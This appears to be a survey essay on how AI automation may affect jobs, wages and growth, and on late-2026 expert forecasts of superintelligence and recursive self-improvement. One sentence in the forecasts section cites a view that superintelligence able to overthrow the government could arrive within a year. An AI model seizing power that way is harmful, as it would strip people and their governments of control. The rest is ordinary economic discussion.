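Many firms might stop before they had automated a whole job. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that a small fine-tuned model could replace 80% of the labour in sorting items into two categories, and a larger one 91%. The same staff could handle about five times as many items with the small model, or 11 times as many with the larger one. A firm with only three times as many items to sort as before would have no reason to pay for the larger model.

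A long delay followed by rapid change is more likely if computing is plentiful and AI lacks a few essential abilities. Suppose a job has ten equally long, essential tasks and AI can do nine of them. People can spend all their time on the tenth and complete up to ten times as many jobs, so their pay may rise sharply. When AI learns the tenth task, their pay immediately drops to the cost of the computing that could replace them. Restrepo warns that inequality could rise sharply during the transition, as some workers earn large temporary premiums and others suddenly lose theirs.

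In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to wait until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Economic statistics could therefore look disappointing until shortly before then. Customers and owners of computers would then gain quickly, but many occupations would lose work at about the same time, leaving displaced workers few other jobs to move into. Jones adds that weak links may also make the risks arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

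Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion. Forethought doubts this is the most likely path, because technology rarely advances in such large jumps and AI systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of the economy. In an alternative that Forethought calls the "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up growth in many industries. Governments and companies then gain experience with capable agents before the intelligence explosion begins, but they may also have to deal with mass redundancies and new trillionaires.

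The third possibility is that software and other digital work change rapidly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. A general system that does only cognitive work would tend to produce this pattern, because it can write a program in seconds but can't repair a roof. Junior programmers and analysts would probably be the first to lose out. The owners of AI companies would gain, and so would experienced people who direct AI agents, for as long as the agents needed direction.

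Electricians, builders and carers might gain next, because their work would become scarcer relative to what AI could produce and its price would rise. Their advantage could shrink as former office workers retrained and competed with them, and later as robots improved. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, even unlimited cognitive work would raise national output by less than a fifth, so millions of office workers could have to change occupation in a decade when output growth looked ordinary.

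### Forecasts of late 2026

Researchers' forecasts of when AI will surpass human experts now range from next year to well after 2040. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a summary of Christiano's view that, if nothing slows development, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

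In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) discussed the same question with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and sees an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts that chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His timelines seem to have shortened considerably since Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu. In that interview, the two compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower.

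Erdil attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI systems doing AI research keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computers, and each improvement makes those systems more capable. This loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and he expects a large acceleration to follow.

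This is a dispute about weak links inside AI research. If AI researchers need more computing power for experiments, adding researchers or improving them will achieve little while the supply of computers stays the same. If they can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, the loop can continue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing cover almost the whole range from no substitution to easy substitution.

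Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has succeeded at, because researchers can state a clear problem and check whether a change improves a model, and they rarely need new theory. He also cites METR's assessment that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

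Growth forecasts depend on more than AI's abilities, because even AI that surpasses every expert would have to reach the rest of the economy. Acemoglu, cited by Jones and Tonetti, estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Forecasts of 30% growth by 2040 assume that AI soon takes over most tasks, including physical ones, and that institutions allow this. Someone could agree with Patel about 2030 and still expect ordinary growth that year, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build.

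Patel does not think current systems can automate office work in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in real jobs. His forecast depends on automated AI research supplying those abilities. If that research makes AI systems better at programming and mathematics but not at learning on the job, change could remain rapid in software and slow in most other work.
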